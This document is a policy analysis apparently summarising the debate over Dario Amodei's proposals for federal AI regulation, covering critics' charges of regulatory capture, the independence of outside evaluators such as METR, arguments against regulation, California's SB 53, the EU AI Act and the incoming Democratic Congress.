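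Even if Amodei is sincere, that doesn't answer Karpf's more specific point that Amodei wants the government to require what Anthropic already does, which gives the company a head start. This is true of risk assessments and embedded evaluators, but much less true of the two limits on speed, which Anthropic has adopted only in weaker forms or not at all. The leading company would usually reach a capability threshold first and have to wait while others approached it.

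Karpf also wrote that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. That was already inaccurate in September, because the June essay had asked for compulsory tests and a government power to block models. Self-regulation is a fair description of the Accord, though, which Amodei signed later that month.

Karpf's warning about the evaluators is more troubling. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects evaluators who do similar work for a fifth of the pay either to apply for those jobs or to be outmatched. Anthropic offered a job to a member of the METR team, who declined it, but some evaluators will accept such offers.

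Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. He blames a lack of government enforcement. But the law required Enron to have an outside auditor, and Andersen was itself regulated. It also earned large consulting fees from Enron. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services an auditor may sell to a client and creating a body to inspect auditors. Evaluators required by law would need similar rules, or they could end up as friendly to the company as voluntary ones.

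In September Amodei wrote that Anthropic advocates regulation even when this gets it accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. In November he said the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is true of some occasions but not others.

The details of the November plan are a better defence against the charge of regulatory capture than Anthropic's record is. An industry that wanted to capture its regulator would usually ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield companies that follow federal rules from lawsuits. Amodei asks for neither. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they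 cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every regulation.

### The case against regulation

In June, Amodei set out two of the better arguments against regulating AI. The first, which he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often know too little to make complicated economic trade-offs well. The second is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily, so an early law may address the wrong problems. He thinks the second argument has lost its force now that the risks are visible. The first is as strong as ever, because a regulator would depend on companies and evaluators for nearly everything it knew. That is a reason to give the regulator people inside the companies, as he proposes.

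Opponents also worry that compliance would burden smaller companies more. If it cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue at a company earning $500 million but 50% at one earning $10 million. Amodei's plan avoids most of this problem by exempting companies far from the frontier. But a challenger would face the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders, when that cost would benefit the leaders most.

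Officials could also abuse a statute that let them stop training runs, since it would give them another way to punish a company they disliked. Amodei's administrative process would help, particularly if courts could review decisions quickly. The government showed in June that it can remove a model without such a law, so a statute with clear limits might leave companies better protected than they are now.

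Trump usually objects that rules would hand the lead to China. Amodei would protect the lead by other means, and Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Lifland, by contrast, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, it should resume as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks Amodei's domestic rules help but can't make the risk "very small".

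### Existing law and the new Congress

California requires large frontier developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Under SB 53, each developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual outside audits.

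SB 53 also counts a model as a frontier model only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. The duty to report on each new release may therefore not apply to them, depending on how the state counts later rounds of training. Anthropic publishes system cards for those models, but it may be doing so voluntarily.

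The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers can do this themselves, but since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been able to evaluate such models or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to a model, a right METR does not have anywhere. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

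A voluntary code of practice adds to the Act. Companies that signed it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to bring in independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models. They may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could matter for some time.

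Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 after winning the November elections, as Parekh notes. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing. This improves the prospects of a federal law, but Trump can veto one, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach the two thirds of each house required to override him. A compromise with the White House might well include the limit on state laws that Amodei opposes, since the administration has long wanted one.

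The new majority won't need Trump's signature to investigate, because congressional committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. From January, a committee could demand the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November report, as Kelsey Piper suggested.
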